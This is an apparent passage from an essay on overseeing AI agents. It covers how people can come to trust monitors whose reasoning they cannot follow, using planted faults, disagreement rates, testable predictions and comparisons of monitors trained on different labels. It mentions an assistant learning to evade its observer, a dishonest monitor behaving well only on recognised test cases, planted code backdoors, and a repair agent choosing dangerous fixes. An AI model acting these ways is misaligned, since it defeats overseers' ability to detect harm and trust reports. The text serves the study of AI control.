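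A stronger test would use a model with a hidden goal. The observer and the assistant share weights, and training one changed the other, so harmful tendencies in the assistant could spread to the observer. The paper also advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Like the activation oracles, the observer learned only from questions and answers in ordinary language, so it may have access to a machine-only concept without being able to describe it.

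### What could justify trusting the verdict

Suppose a monitor warns that one of the agent's repairs is dangerous, based on a concept that nobody can learn. A second monitor could confirm the warning, but people might not understand its concepts either. Adding a third would repeat the problem, so at some point people need something they can check for themselves.

Overseers can sometimes check an alarm without understanding the reasons for it. In the Backdoor Code game, a hidden fault counted only if the model that planted it could supply an input that made the program go wrong. Overseers could ask a monitor for the same kind of evidence, such as an input that lets an attacker into the repaired program, and then run it. But no single input can prove that a repair is safe, so overseers have to rely most on trust when the monitor raises no alarm.

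Overseers can also ask the observer for predictions. In the earlier example, the repair agent chose the dangerous repair in 30 jobs out of 100. The observer might predict that this would fall to one in 100 if next year's update left that part of the program alone. Overseers could test this by running the agent on both versions of the task and counting the dangerous repairs, though someone would first have to think of asking about the update. If many such predictions came true, overseers would have good reason to think the observer tracks whatever steers the agent's choices, even if they never learned what it was. This would show that the observer can predict what the agent will do, but not that it can identify harmful results.

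Cases with known answers test the judgement of harm more directly. Some can be hard, because a person who plants a fault knows where it is even if no reviewer could find it. If a monitor finds all of 300 planted faults, its miss rate on faults of that kind is probably below 1%, since a monitor that missed 1% would find all 300 only about 5% of the time. But this is weak evidence about faults that no person could have planted. Jeon and colleagues found failures on unfamiliar cases, which is a reason not to assume that the miss rate would be the same for those faults. A dishonest monitor might also recognise the planted cases and behave well only on them.

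Disagreement between differently trained monitors can reveal problems on cases where nobody knows the answer. If two monitors disagree on 9% of yes-or-no cases, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 4.5% and could be much higher. The two monitors in the earlier example also disagreed that often, but each was wrong on 10% of cases. When they agreed, they were still wrong 6% of the time, compared with about 1% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

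People can get some value from a monitor they don't fully trust. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who talked to an unreliable AI assistant did better on difficult questions than the assistant alone or people alone. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, but people might not be able to check a monitor's verdict on a concept that has no human words.

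Monitors trained on the same human labels could all learn to predict what a person would believe, so they would give the same wrong answers where people are mistaken. Overseers would learn more by comparing one of them with a monitor trained on recorded outcomes, such as which repairs later let attackers in. If the second monitor repeatedly flagged repairs that the first did not, overseers could investigate those repairs first, without deciding in advance which monitor to trust.
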